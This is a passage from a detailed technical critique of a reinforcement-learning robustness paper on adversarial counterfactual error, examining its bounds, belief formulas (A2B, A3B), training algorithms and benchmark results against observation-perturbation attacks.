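$$\delta(s_o, b) = R(s_o, \pi(I)) - R(b, \pi(I)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'_o \sim P(\cdot \mid b, \pi(I))}\left[\delta(s'_o, b')\right].$$

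At each step, adversarial counterfactual error adds the difference between the reward the observation suggests and the reward the agent should expect under its belief. It takes the next observation from the attacked process, whereas CCER continues as if the current observation were true.

Unrolling the recursion shows what C-ACoE measures. The expected rewards under the belief add up to $U(b)$. Let $W$ be the sum of the other terms, the discounted reward that the agent would appear to earn if it took each observation under attack at face value. Then $\delta = W - U$, and

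$$V - U = (V - W) + (W - U).$$

C-ACoE is the second part, the amount by which false observations exaggerate the agent's rewards. It omits $V - W$, the loss from following a path that looks worse even to the agent. If a false observation makes a robot fall and its sensors then correctly show that it is on the ground, the reward it loses while lying there counts toward $V - W$ but not C-ACoE.

### The proof of the bound

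Theorem 3.2 in the paper limits the omitted part. Let $K$ be the largest value of $V$ in any state. Let $\Xi$ be an upper limit on the total variation distance between $T(\cdot \mid s_o, a)$, the next observation if $s_o$ is true and there is no attack, and $P(\cdot \mid b, a)$, the next observation under attack. The limit has to hold for every observation, belief and action that can occur together. Then

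$$\left|V(s_o) - U(b) - \delta(s_o,b)\right| \le \frac{\gamma K \Xi}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof has four steps. Write $a$ for $\pi(I)$.

1. Subtract the equation for $U$ from the equation for $V$. This leaves the one-step difference $R(s_o,a) - R(b,a)$ and two discounted future values, which average over different distributions.
2. Add and subtract $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s'_o)]$, the face value of the next observation under attack. The result is

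$$V(s_o) - U(b) = R(s_o,a) - R(b,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[V(s'_o) - U(b')\right] + \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{T}[V(s'_o)] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s'_o)]\right).$$

3. Bound the final bracket. The paper scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so $V$ lies between 0 and $K$. Moving a share $\Xi$ of the probability can therefore change the average of $V$ by at most $K\Xi$.
4. Unroll. The middle term is the ACoE at the next step, so steps 1 to 3 apply to it again. The one-step differences add up to $\delta(s_o,b)$, and the mismatch terms add up to at most $\gamma K\Xi(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \gamma K\Xi/(1-\gamma)$.

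The same argument with the signs reversed gives the lower limit.

### How tight the bound is

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, every return lies between 0 and 100, so $K$ can be as large as 100. With $K = 100$, a mismatch of 1% gives a bound of 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 99. The theorem bounds $|V - W|$, which cannot exceed 100 anyway, so it rules out almost nothing in this case.

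Part of the problem is the method of proof. The theorem resembles the simulation lemma, a standard result about how much a policy's value can differ between two models of an environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual recursive proof overcounts. It adds a new mismatch at every step as if no probability had been misplaced earlier, so the total misplaced probability soon exceeds 1. They instead tracked the overlap between the two distributions, which retains at least a fraction $1 - \Xi$ of its size at each step.

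Their argument also works for $V - W$, because both processes start from the same observation and the policy takes the same actions until the observations first differ. It gives

$$|V - W| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\Xi)}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 100$, the two limits are as follows.

| Mismatch $\Xi$ | Theorem 3.2 | Tracking the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
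| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 |
| 100% | 9,900 | 99 |

Lobel and Parr proved that no smaller limit holds for every pair of models. In their example, one model stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. In the other, each step has a small probability of moving from that state to a second one, where the reward is always 0. A 1% mismatch can therefore eliminate half of the possible return. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from such results that improvements have to come from the training objective rather than tighter analysis.

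The mismatch in the usual test environments is also far above 1%. Total variation treats two distributions with no outcome in common as completely different, even when their outcomes are almost identical. In MuJoCo, the current state and action determine the next state exactly, so if the adversary shifts the next observation by any amount from the one that would have followed $s_o$, the mismatch is 100% and neither limit in the table is useful.

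### The version for small shifts

An appendix to the paper gives a second bound that takes the size of a shift into account. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. If an adversary shifts every outcome by 0.01, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.01, while the total variation distance may be 1. The bound needs two assumptions about smoothness:

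- The value $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between two states.
- If two states are within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ of each other, the same action leads from them to distributions of next states that are at most $\xi$ apart.

It then follows that

$$\left|V(s_o) - U(b) - \delta(s_o,b)\right| \le \frac{\gamma L(\xi + \varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The sum $\xi + \varepsilon$ comes from two effects. The true state may differ from the observed one by up to $\varepsilon$, which shifts the next state by up to $\xi$ on average. The adversary can then shift the next observation by another $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by $L$ converts this distance into a change in value, and the rest of the proof is the same as before.

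With $\gamma = 0.99$ and returns between 0 and 100, the bound is informative only if $L(\xi+\varepsilon)$ is below about 1.01, so a shift of $\xi + \varepsilon$ must change the value by no more than roughly the largest one-step reward. If $\varepsilon$ and $\xi$ are both 0.1 and $L$ is 1, the bound is 19.8, which is informative. If the robot is beside a drop and its value falls from 100 to 0 within a distance of 0.2, the bound is 9,900.

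Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham conclude that an adversary can exploit systems without these two properties. This is true beside a drop, but it does not follow from the theorem, which limits the loss only when the properties hold. At a junction where a tiny difference in position sends a car down one of two equally good roads, $\xi$ is large, but the adversary gains nothing by confusing the driver.

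### Whether the agent can control the mismatch

The paper justifies minimising C-ACoE alone on the grounds that the agent has no control over the mismatch in transitions. This is correct for the constant $\Xi$, because its definition covers every observation, belief and action, whatever the policy does. It is not correct for the loss that $\Xi$ bounds. Without the inequality in step 3, the proof gives an exact expression:

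$$V - U - \delta = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \gamma^{t+1}\left(\mathbb{E}_{T}[V(s'_o)] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s'_o)]\right),$$

where the outer average follows the path that the agent takes under attack. Each term depends on where the policy has led the agent and which action it takes there. The same structure appears in the proof of a simulation lemma in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, where the difference in value is a discounted sum of one-step errors along the path.

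The fork with the altered sign shows the difference this makes. The open branch gives a reward of 8 one step later, the closed branch gives 0 and the detour gives 6, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the sign is false with probability $p$, and the driver can see on arrival whether the branch is open. Following the sign gives $V = 7.2$ and $U = 7.2(1-p)$, so its ACoE is $7.2p$. Its C-ACoE is zero, because no choice earns a reward at the fork and the driver's observation on the branch is accurate. The mismatch therefore accounts for the whole loss, which the driver can avoid by taking the detour. Nominal value minus C-ACoE ranks following the sign above the detour, 7.2 to 5.4, whatever weight C-ACoE is given, although the detour is better under attack once $p$ exceeds 1/4.

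If the adversary also makes the closed branch look open, the result reverses. The apparent reward on arrival is 8 and the expected reward is $8(1-p)$, so C-ACoE includes the full $7.2p$ and the mismatch is zero. The surrogate therefore includes the loss only if the deception lasts until the reward arrives.

Ignoring the mismatch also conflicts with the paper's stated aim of reducing both behaviours and states that add unnecessary risk, because an agent lowers its mismatch by avoiding risky states. The surrogate is better defended on practical grounds. Calculating the mismatch requires the transition probabilities and the adversary's rule, and an agent that learns only from experience knows neither. A designer who simulated the adversary during training could estimate $U$ directly from the attacked return and would not need the surrogate.

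### Using only the current observation

Even C-ACoE is too hard to compute exactly, because the Bayesian belief also requires the transition probabilities and the adversary's rule. Keeping track of the history adds to the work. With ten candidate states behind each observation, five observations have 100,000 possible combinations. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham therefore restrict both the policy and the belief to the current observation. If $a$ is the action that the policy takes at $s_o$, C-ACoE becomes

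$$\delta(s_o) = \big[R(s_o,a) - R(b(s_o),a)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s'_o)\right].$$

The true state $s$ and the action lead to a new true state $s'$, and the adversary then chooses the next observation $s'_o$.

The agent does not see the true states $s$ and $s'$, but a simulator can supply samples of the next observation without revealing the transition probabilities.

Proposition 4.1 states that the smallest possible C-ACoE satisfies an optimality equation of the kind that Q-learning solves. In both the first version and the revision it reads

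$$\delta^*(s_o) = \min_a \left\{ R(s_o, \pi(s_o)) - R(b(s_o), a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\delta^*(s'_o)\right] \right\}.$$

The first reward uses the current policy's action and the second uses the new action $a$, so their difference is not the C-ACoE of either action. Suppose the driver currently goes fast on "far" and believes with probability 2/3 that the road is clear. The formula gives 3.3 for fast, 2.3 for medium, 4 for slow and 9 for stopping, so minimizing it selects medium. But the C-ACoE of medium is 1.3, and the true minimum is zero, for slow or stopping.

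The DQN algorithm in the paper's appendix uses the same action $a$ in both rewards. This gives the right minimum for a single decision, but the action it recommends is less sensible. The proposition's formula selects the speed with the highest expected reward under the belief. The algorithm's cost does not distinguish driving slowly from stopping in the road, so the algorithm relies on the ordinary return to rule out stopping.

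A second problem with the proposition is that its proof treats observations as the states of a Markov decision process. The next observation depends on the hidden true state, and $s_o$ alone does not determine how likely each hidden state is. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Amit Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives two conditions that guarantee an optimality equation. The information the agent keeps must predict both the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history would. A Bayesian belief meets both conditions, but a window of recent observations, including a window of just one, generally does not.

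Suppose the driver first chooses between a busy street, where the road ahead is clear 20% of the time, and a quiet one, where it is clear 80% of the time. The adversary again disguises half of all close cars. When the driver sees "far" on the busy street, the road is clear with probability 1/3, and medium is the best speed, with an expected reward of 6.3. On the quiet street, the probability is 8/9, and fast is best, with an expected reward of 8.9. If the two streets look the same, a belief $b(s_o)$ based only on the view is wrong on at least one of them, so the driver needs to remember which street it chose.

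Changing the choice of street also changes which states the driver could be in when it observes "far", and therefore the best speed for a driver without memory. To handle this, van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, change the policy one time step at a time, recalculating the affected quantities after each change. Their method never makes the policy worse, but it may stop at a policy that can be improved only by changing several steps at once. Finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard.

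The restriction to the current observation is common in practice, and Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham cite earlier work that uses it. In *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, which they cite, Müller and Montúfar (2021) note that the best behaviour under partial observability may require memory. The loss from acting without memory is often moderate. In a benchmark by Cohen and Parmentier, cited by van Zuijlen and Antunes, policies without memory came within 20% of the optimum on 60% of the problems. However, those problems have fixed observation probabilities, and an adversary could choose its deceptions to exploit an agent without memory.

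The revised paper calls $b(s_o)$ a "surrogate belief", where the first version called it a belief, and so acknowledges part of this simplification. It also adds a version of the method that uses two successive observations. The main method computes the belief from the policy's action probabilities, without any Bayesian update from the past. The one-step cost in Proposition 4.1 therefore changes whenever the policy does, which is another departure from an ordinary Markov decision process.

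## Adversarial counterfactual error in practice: beliefs, training and results

Because the agent cannot compute the Bayesian belief that C-ACoE requires, Belaire and colleagues derive a substitute from the agent's policy. An adversary does damage only by changing the agent's action, so they treat a hidden state as more likely when the policy's action in that state differs more from its action at the observation.

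### Two formulas for the belief

The simpler formula is A2B (adversary-aware belief estimation). It compares the action probabilities $\pi(s)$ in each state $s$ of the neighbourhood with the action probabilities $\pi(s_o)$ at the observation:

$$b(s) = \frac{e^{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi(s_o))}}{\sum_{s' \in N(s_o)} e^{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(s')\,\|\,\pi(s_o))}}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it has no upper limit. Suppose a robot's action has one component. A state whose mean action is three standard deviations from the observation's has a divergence of 4.5 and a weight of about 90, while a state with the same action as the observation has a weight of 1. If nine of ten candidate states agree with the observation and the tenth is three standard deviations away, the tenth gets 91% of the belief.

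A3B (adversary-attack-aware belief estimation) also asks whether an adversary in state $s$ would have picked this observation. Let $\nu(s)$ be the false observation that changes the agent's action most in state $s$. Each state gets the score

$$z(s) = \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(s_o)\,\|\,\pi(s))}{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(\nu(s))\,\|\,\pi(s))},$$

and its belief is proportional to $e^{z(s)}$, scaled so that the probabilities over the neighbourhood add up to 1.

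Suppose the observation produces a divergence of 1 from each of two hidden states. In the first state, the best available attack would have produced a divergence of 4, so the score is 0.25. In the second, no attack would have produced more than 1, so the score is 1. A3B assigns a higher probability to the second state, because an adversary in the first would have had a better attack available.

Finding $\nu(s)$ takes a 50-step PGD search for every candidate state, so ten candidates require 500 gradient steps per observation. A2B needs only the policy's outputs.

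Both formulas assume an adversary that tries to change the action as much as possible. This describes MAD, but PA-AD and SA-RL aim for the lowest return and may choose a smaller change that lowers the return more. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that their method's beliefs depend on the divergence being a good measure of an attack's strength. They report that this divergence worked better than the distance between states, other divergences or the minimum reward, but give no scores for these alternatives.

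### The observed state always counts least

In both formulas, the divergence is zero at $s = s_o$, its minimum. Under both beliefs, a true observation is therefore the least likely explanation, or tied for least likely. This holds even if nobody has ever attacked the agent, in which case the exact ACoE would be zero for every action.

Belaire and colleagues write that their balance of risk and reward comes from an "empirical belief about the adversary obtained from observations". But the formulas use only the present observation and the policy. They contain no record of past attacks and no information about how common each state is, so the agent cannot learn from experience how suspicious to be. The robustness weight $\lambda$ has to settle that. For a single decision, the objective is

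$$R(s_o,a) - \lambda\,[R(s_o,a) - R(b,a)] = (1-\lambda)\,R(s_o,a) + \lambda\, R(b,a),$$

so $\lambda$ acts as an assumed probability that the agent should stop taking the observation at face value and use the belief.

A3B's weights also span a narrow range. If the search finds the most disruptive observation, no score exceeds 1, and every weight lies between 1 and $e \approx 2.72$. With ten candidates, the most suspicious state can get at most $e/(e+9) \approx 0.23$ of the belief, and the least suspicious at least $1/(1+9e) \approx 0.04$. However many candidates there are, A3B can move at most about 24% of the probability away from an equal split. Its belief is therefore much closer to a plain average over the neighbourhood than that of A2B, which can put nearly all the probability on one state.

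### The driver's choice under each belief

Suppose the driver with the ordinary policy, who goes fast on "far" and slow on "near", sees "far". If a car is close, "far" is the only false view available, so the state "near" scores 1. The state "far" scores 0. A3B therefore gives "near" a probability of $e/(1+e) \approx 0.73$, whether cars are close half the time or once a year.

The error is then 7.3 for fast, 2.9 for medium, and zero for slow and stop. Fast scores $10 - 7.3\lambda$, medium $9 - 2.9\lambda$ and slow 6, so medium scores highest once the weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.23, and slow does once it exceeds 1.03. At $\lambda = 1$ the driver still chooses medium, whereas the single-decision maximin rule chooses slow. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the value used in the experiments, the driver chooses fast.

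A2B is more cautious. If the driver picks the preferred speed 97% of the time and each other speed 1% of the time, the divergence is about 4.4 and "near" gets a probability of 0.99. Medium then replaces fast at 0.17, and slow replaces medium at 0.76. These thresholds are close to CCER's, 1/6 and 3/4, because a belief this concentrated nearly reproduces CCER's minimum.

When the view is "near", A3B gives "far" a probability of 0.73, so the error is −7.3 for fast and −2.9 for medium. The objective therefore rewards the driver for going faster towards a visible car, because the car is probably fake according to the belief. Above a weight of 0.34, medium scores better than slow. CCER never rewards this, because its minimum includes the observed state.

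At weights between 0.5 and 1.03, the driver ends up at medium speed whatever the view, which happens to be the policy with the highest worst-case return. Between 0.34 and 0.5, the choice never settles. Once the driver goes at medium speed on both views, the actions agree and the A3B score becomes 0/0. If the program then splits the belief equally, slow is again better on "near", because it scores 6 and medium scores $5 + 2\lambda$. Going slow makes the actions differ, so the belief returns to 0.73 and medium is better again. Even a slight difference between the two action distributions has this effect, because A3B compares an attack only with the best alternative attack. A2B's belief changes gradually as the actions diverge, so a policy that randomises can settle somewhere in between.

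### Training with PPO

The PPO version repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts for a number of episodes, and the program records observations, actions and rewards.
2. For each observation, the program samples ten neighbouring states, computes the belief over them, and finds the one-step error $R(s_o,a) - \sum_s b(s) R(s,a)$.
3. It adds up the discounted errors from each step to the end of the episode. This sum, $\hat{\delta}_t$, is the C-ACoE still to come.
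4. It computes PPO's usual advantage $\hat{A}_t$ and replaces it with $\hat{A}_t - \lambda \hat{\delta}_t$.
5. It updates the policy with PPO's clipped loss.
6. It trains one network to predict the return and another to predict $\hat{\delta}_t$, each by reducing the squared error.

Unlike an ordinary advantage, the sum $\hat{\delta}_t$ has no average subtracted. Belaire and colleagues tried an advantage-like version and found that it did not help.

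Suppose a driver who sees "far" chooses medium with probability 0.8 and fast and slow with probability 0.1 each. The ordinary advantages are 1.2 for fast, 0.2 for medium and −2.8 for slow. With A3B and $\lambda = 0.2$, they become −0.26, −0.38 and −2.8. All three are negative, so PPO lowers the probability of whichever action was sampled. Over many samples these changes cancel, and fast still becomes more likely relative to the others because its value is the least negative. Learning moves in the right direction on average, but individual updates are noisier, and the noise grows with $\lambda$.

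### Training with DQN

The DQN version keeps two networks, $Q$ for ordinary action values and $\delta$ for C-ACoE:

1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest $Q(s_o,a) - \lambda\,\delta(s_o,a)$, and sometimes a random one.
2. The program samples neighbouring states, computes the belief, and records the one-step error for the action taken.
3. It stores the step in a memory and later draws random batches from it.
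4. It moves each network's prediction towards a target that combines the immediate reward or error with an estimate for the next observation. Slowly updated copies of the networks provide these estimates, as in standard DQN.

The agent can choose any action here, including the compromises that RAD-DRN ruled out. The paper's latest version states Proposition 4.1 with the same action in both rewards, as this algorithm does, but its proof still uses the current policy's action in the first reward.

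### Whether the agent meets attacks in training

The agent probably receives clean observations during training. Belaire and colleagues class their methods as adversary-agnostic, which their earlier paper on regret defined as receiving no perturbations while training. The PGD search in A3B provides scores for the belief, and the description doesn't mention feeding its results to the agent as observations. However, the definition of C-ACoE draws the next observation from the attacked process, and the DQN algorithm stores the true state separately from the observed one. Both details suggest that an adversary is active during training.

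If so, the next observation is the true next state, and the sum follows the path that the agent takes without an attack, as in CCER. The method that Belaire and colleagues tested would then differ from CCER mainly in averaging over a belief instead of taking a minimum. Like CCER, it would not account for deceptions that lead the agent somewhere worse, such as the altered sign at the fork.

### Rewards at states the agent never visited

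The one-step error includes the reward that the agent's action would have earned in each neighbouring state. The DQN algorithm treats these rewards as known. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) write in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that ACoE needs a reward model over neighbouring states as well as the network for the error, much as RAD-PPO needed a network for the minimum reward.

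Such a model learns from states the agent visited. Randomly shifting every component of a robot's observation may produce a posture and a set of speeds that cannot occur together, and the model then has to extrapolate.

Another problem would remain even with a perfect reward model. HalfCheetah is rewarded mainly for forward speed, so for a given action, a neighbouring state earns slightly more if its speed is slightly higher and slightly less if its speed is slightly lower. If the policy also responds smoothly, shifting the observation up or down changes the action by the same amount, so both formulas weight the two neighbours equally. Their rewards then average to the reward at the observed state, so the error is zero however steeply the reward falls in one direction, whereas CCER would count the full drop.

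The error therefore responds only to unevenness in the neighbourhood, such as a sharp drop on one side. When the reward is linear in one component, A3B's error would reach only about 24% of the largest drop, even if every suspicious state lay on the lower-reward side.

Sampling adds noise to this small quantity. When the exact error is zero, an estimate from ten random neighbours with equal weights would typically be too high or too low by about 18% of the largest drop. The paper proves that the sampled average approaches the full one as the number of samples grows. But a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, would require roughly 550 samples to guarantee that A3B's total weight is within 10% of its correct value 95% of the time.

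Belaire and colleagues varied the sample size on HalfCheetah and found that it hardly mattered. With two samples, the policy scored 5,521 with true observations and 4,981 under MAD. With ten, it scored 5,528 and 4,986. They attribute this to the exponential in the belief formula, which favours extreme values. That could explain the result for A2B, but the scores in this test match those of A3B, whose weights differ by at most a factor of $e$. Another possible explanation is that the estimated error carries little information about the neighbourhood at either sample size.

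### Results on the robots

Belaire and colleagues trained five policies per method, each with a different random seed, and tested each policy for 50 episodes. The attacks were MAD with a budget of 0.15, a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.1, and PA-AD, which they trained for 500 episodes against each finished policy. The average scores on HalfCheetah were as follows.

| Agent | True observations | MAD | PGD | PA-AD |
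|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 5,794 | 1,491 | −27 | −388 |
| RADIAL | 4,724 | 4,008 | 3,911 | 3,441 |
| WocaR | 5,220 | 3,530 | 3,475 | 4,148 |
| RAD | 4,426 | 4,240 | 4,022 | 4,233 |
| A2B | 5,192 | 4,855 | 4,722 | 4,393 |
| A3B | 5,538 | 4,986 | 5,110 | 4,478 |

A3B scored only 4% lower than plain PPO with true observations and had the highest score under each of the three attacks. It also did well on the other robots. The next table gives the score with true observations, then the lowest score under the three attacks.

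| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 4,128 / 128 | 5,002 / 427 | 5,620 / −121 |
| RADIAL | 3,737 / 2,288 | 5,251 / 3,480 | 5,841 / 2,567 |
| WocaR | 3,136 / 1,510 | 4,594 / 3,895 | 5,421 / 2,779 |
| RAD | 3,473 / 2,403 | 4,743 / 3,864 | 4,780 / 2,756 |
| A2B | 3,710 / 2,441 | 4,760 / 3,997 | 5,511 / 2,821 |
| A3B | 3,766 / 2,580 | 5,341 / 4,931 | 5,580 / 3,205 |

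The lead is large on Walker2d and modest on Hopper and Ant. PA-AD still cut A3B's score by 31% on Hopper and 43% on Ant. PROTECTED, a defence that switches between several policies and adapts over many test episodes, scored higher than A3B against PA-AD on every robot except HalfCheetah.

The gaits on HalfCheetah also differed. Plain PPO pushed with only the back leg. WocaR had the steadiest posture, and A3B used both legs but kept a wider range of motion than WocaR. Belaire and colleagues take this as a sign that maximum stability is not always necessary.

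WocaR scored higher against PA-AD than against MAD, with 4,148 and 3,530 on HalfCheetah and 2,387 and 1,510 on Hopper. This is unexpected because PA-AD plans ahead, so it should do at least as much damage as MAD with the same budget. Either the PA-AD adversaries were not close to the worst case, or the two scores came from different agents or budgets. Liang and colleagues trained 100 PA-AD adversaries per agent. Andam and colleagues later used 2,328 learned attackers per agent because the settings that work best against one agent often fail against another.

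The ranking also depends on which WocaR agent is used, as it did for RAD. Liang and colleagues' own agent scored higher than A3B on HalfCheetah, both with true observations and under MAD.

### Results on roads and in video games

On the simulated motorway, A3B scored 23.8 with true observations, 23.2 under MAD and 22.6 under PGD. In the same order, A2B scored 24.8, 23.1 and 20.8, and RAD-PPO scored 21.0, 20.6 and 20.0. The PGD scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.1 for A3B, so its lead of 2.6 over RAD-PPO under PGD may be due to chance. The difference was clearer where a second road merges with the first. A3B scored 14.9 there in all three cases, while under PGD RAD-PPO fell from 13.9 to 11.7 and plain PPO fell from 14.9 to 10.4.

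At the roundabout, A3B scored between 10.2 and 10.5, and RAD-PPO scored between 9.0 and 9.2. At the intersection under MAD, A2B kept its full score of 10 while A3B fell to 9.7, one of the few cases where the simpler belief did better.

In the Atari games, both methods used DQN. Under MAD, A3B scored 20.8 in Pong, 31.0 in Freeway, 1,230 in BankHeist and 41,001 in RoadRunner. The largest gain over RAD-DRN was in RoadRunner, where RAD-DRN scored 29,090. The attack lowered A3B's score in that game by only 7%, from 44,290. In Pong, where rewards are sparse, RAD-DRN scored only 14, while A2B and A3B scored above 20 with an error term of the same kind. Averaging instead of taking the minimum cannot create a signal where all the rewards are equal, so some other difference in training probably explains the improvement.

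The Atari comparison leaves out RAD-PPO, the strongest agent in the regret paper. In BankHeist, RAD-PPO had scored 1,335 against PGD and 1,301 against the learned adversary, more than A2B's 1,240 against PGD and 1,230 against MAD. The undefended agent is plain PPO, but all the defended agents use DQN.

### How much the robustness weight matters

Belaire and colleagues trained HalfCheetah agents with several values of $\lambda$.

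| $\lambda$ | True observations | MAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,620 | 4,897 | 723 |
| 0.19 | 5,578 | 4,971 | 607 |
| 0.2 | 5,538 | 4,986 | 552 |
| 0.21 | 5,557 | 5,002 | 555 |
| 0.3 | 4,994 | 4,731 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 4,286 | 4,021 | 265 |

Raising the weight to about 0.21 trades a little ordinary return for a little robustness, as intended. Above that, returns with true observations and under attack both fall. The agent with a weight of 0.5 scores 1,334 points lower than the one with 0.1 with true observations and 876 lower under MAD. It is therefore the worse choice, even though it loses much less return when attacked, which is another case of low error with low return. The noisier updates at high weights may also have made the agent worse at running.

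The paper concludes that small changes in $\lambda$ do not matter, and the results for values from 0.19 to 0.21 support this. The choice between 0.2 and 0.3 does matter, and Andam and colleagues count this weight among the most important settings in robust training generally. Belaire and colleagues used 0.2 for all their models because earlier papers had used it. Those papers weighted other penalties, measured in other units, so there is no reason to expect 0.2 to suit C-ACoE.

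The test did not include an agent with a C-ACoE weight $\lambda$ of zero. Plain PPO scored 1,491 under MAD and the agent with a weight of 0.1 scored 4,897, while doubling the weight to 0.2 added only 89 points. Either a very small weight on C-ACoE provides nearly all the robustness, or much of it comes from elsewhere in the training set-up. Apart from the settings listed in the paper, Belaire and colleagues took their hyperparameters from WocaR, whose published code also contains robustness terms. Running the same program with $\lambda = 0$ would distinguish between these explanations, and would be especially informative on the robots, where smooth rewards should make the error nearly cancel.

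Another test raised MAD's budget above the one used elsewhere. On HalfCheetah, A3B scored 4,986 at a budget of 0.15, 4,907 at 0.2 and 3,896 at 0.3. On Hopper, it scored 3,512, 3,367 and 3,023 at the same budgets. The agents had trained with a neighbourhood of radius 0.1 and kept most of their score at three times that distance.

Belaire and colleagues also tried an A3B agent with a memory of two observations. The score under MAD rose from 4,986 to 5,002 on HalfCheetah and from 3,370 to 3,411 on Hopper. These gains of about 1% at most required much more computation, because with ten candidate states at each step the program has to consider 100 pairs.

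### Identical scores under different attacks

Most of the baseline scores in the counterfactual error paper also appear in the regret paper. For many of these scores, the two papers describe the attack differently.

| Agent and task | Score in both papers | Attack in the regret paper | Attack in the counterfactual error paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL, motorway | 2.42 ± 1.3 | learned adversary | MAD |
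| WocaR, RoadRunner | 25,570 ± 390 | learned adversary | MAD |
| RAD-PPO, motorway | 20.02 ± 0.01 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 0.1 |
| WocaR, HalfCheetah | 3,475 ± 610 | PGD, 5/255 | PGD, 0.1 |

For 92 average scores of PPO, CARRL, RADIAL, WocaR and RAD, the two papers give a different attack name or budget, yet 89 of the scores are identical. A budget of 0.1 is about five times 5/255 and more than eight times 3/255, so new tests would almost certainly have produced different numbers. The later paper probably reused the earlier paper's scores.

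How to read the comparison depends on which attacks A2B and A3B faced. If they faced the PGD attack with a budget of 0.1 and the baselines faced a much smaller one, the paper understates the advantage of A2B and A3B under PGD. If all the agents faced the earlier attacks, the rankings hold but the labels are wrong, and A3B has shown less robustness than the stated budget implies. In the driving tasks and Atari games, the MAD column is harder to interpret because the learned adversary in the regret paper attacked only at intervals but could make different kinds of change, so neither it nor MAD is clearly stronger.

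Some baseline scores with true observations did change. WocaR's score on HalfCheetah rose from 3,993 to 5,220, while its score under MAD stayed at 3,530, so its apparent loss under attack grew from 463 to 1,690. Plain PPO's score on Walker2d rose from 3,635 to 5,002, and its scores under attack also stayed the same. The scores with true observations and the scores under attack may therefore come from different agents, even though subtracting one from the other treats them as the same agent.

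The paper also contains a few inconsistencies. A3B scores 23.8 on the motorway in the main results but 25.8 in the comparison with the memory version. That comparison also gives plain PPO a score of 5,620 on HalfCheetah under PGD, while the main results give −27. PPO scores 5,620 on Ant without an attack, so the number was probably copied from there by mistake.

The best evidence for A3B therefore comes from the robots. The MAD attack has the same name and budget in both papers, and the PA-AD scores are new for every method. A3B scores higher than RADIAL, WocaR and RAD in all eight of these comparisons, though the reservations about the strength of PA-AD and the choice of WocaR agent still apply.

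### An attempt to reproduce the method

Belaire and colleagues have published their code. Andam and colleagues tried ACoE in their 2026 study of robust training but left it out of the results because it had not converged after 2 million training steps. That was more than twice as long as Belaire and colleagues trained their robots, which was 900 episodes, or at most 900,000 steps at the usual 1,000 steps per episode. This single failure may be due to the implementation, particularly since the method uses a separate reward model and how to train it is unspecified. Still, the A3B scores have not been independently confirmed.

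Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, estimates the return gap without a belief or any rewards at neighbouring states. It starts from RADIAL's worst-case action probabilities $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, which come from certified bounds on the policy network. It then reweights episodes that the agent has already completed without an attack. An episode of $T$ steps gets the weight

$$\rho = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

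where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced it. Episodes that would be more likely under attack count for more, and the weighted average of their returns is an estimate $\hat{J}_{\text{wc}}$ of the worst-case return. One version of Advis adds the penalty $\max(0,\, J(\pi) - \hat{J}_{\text{wc}})$ to the ordinary loss. This is an estimate of the return gap itself, so it does not depend on how good the false observation looks.

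The weights multiply across steps. If the worst-case probability is 1% lower than the ordinary one at each of 1,000 steps, the episode's weight falls to about 0.00004, and a few unusual episodes dominate the average. Andam and colleagues limit this problem by raising the budget gradually during training and by computing the weights over short stretches of an episode, though short stretches also limit how far ahead the estimate extends. RADIAL's probabilities also need not add up to 1, so the estimate may not match the return under any actual attack. In Andam and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, Advis had better worst-case scores than the other defences they compared.

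## Using the history of observations: pessimistic beliefs and switching between policies

A3B computes its belief from the current observation alone. An agent that also remembers its earlier observations and actions can rule out some of the states the current observation allows. Suppose a driver approaches a stationary car, getting 5 metres closer at each step, and the adversary can alter the reported distance by up to 10 metres. A reading of 70 metres means the true distance is between 60 and 80, so one step later it must be between 55 and 75. If the next reading is 55, that reading alone allows 45 to 65 metres, but the two readings together leave only 55 to 65. A driver who needs 50 metres to stop can wait another step, whereas a cautious driver without memory would brake.

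This works only when false observations contradict each other. An adversary that adds 10 metres to every reading produces a sequence such as 70, 65, 60, which never narrows the range below 20 metres. True readings follow the same pattern, so they don't narrow it either. An agent that tracks possible states can therefore be less certain when nobody is deceiving it than when an adversary sends it contradictory readings.

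### The best defence and its cost

McMahan and colleagues point out that the best defence generally depends on the agent's whole history, and that when it does, so does the best attack on that defence. The driver who had to remember whether the street was busy was one example.

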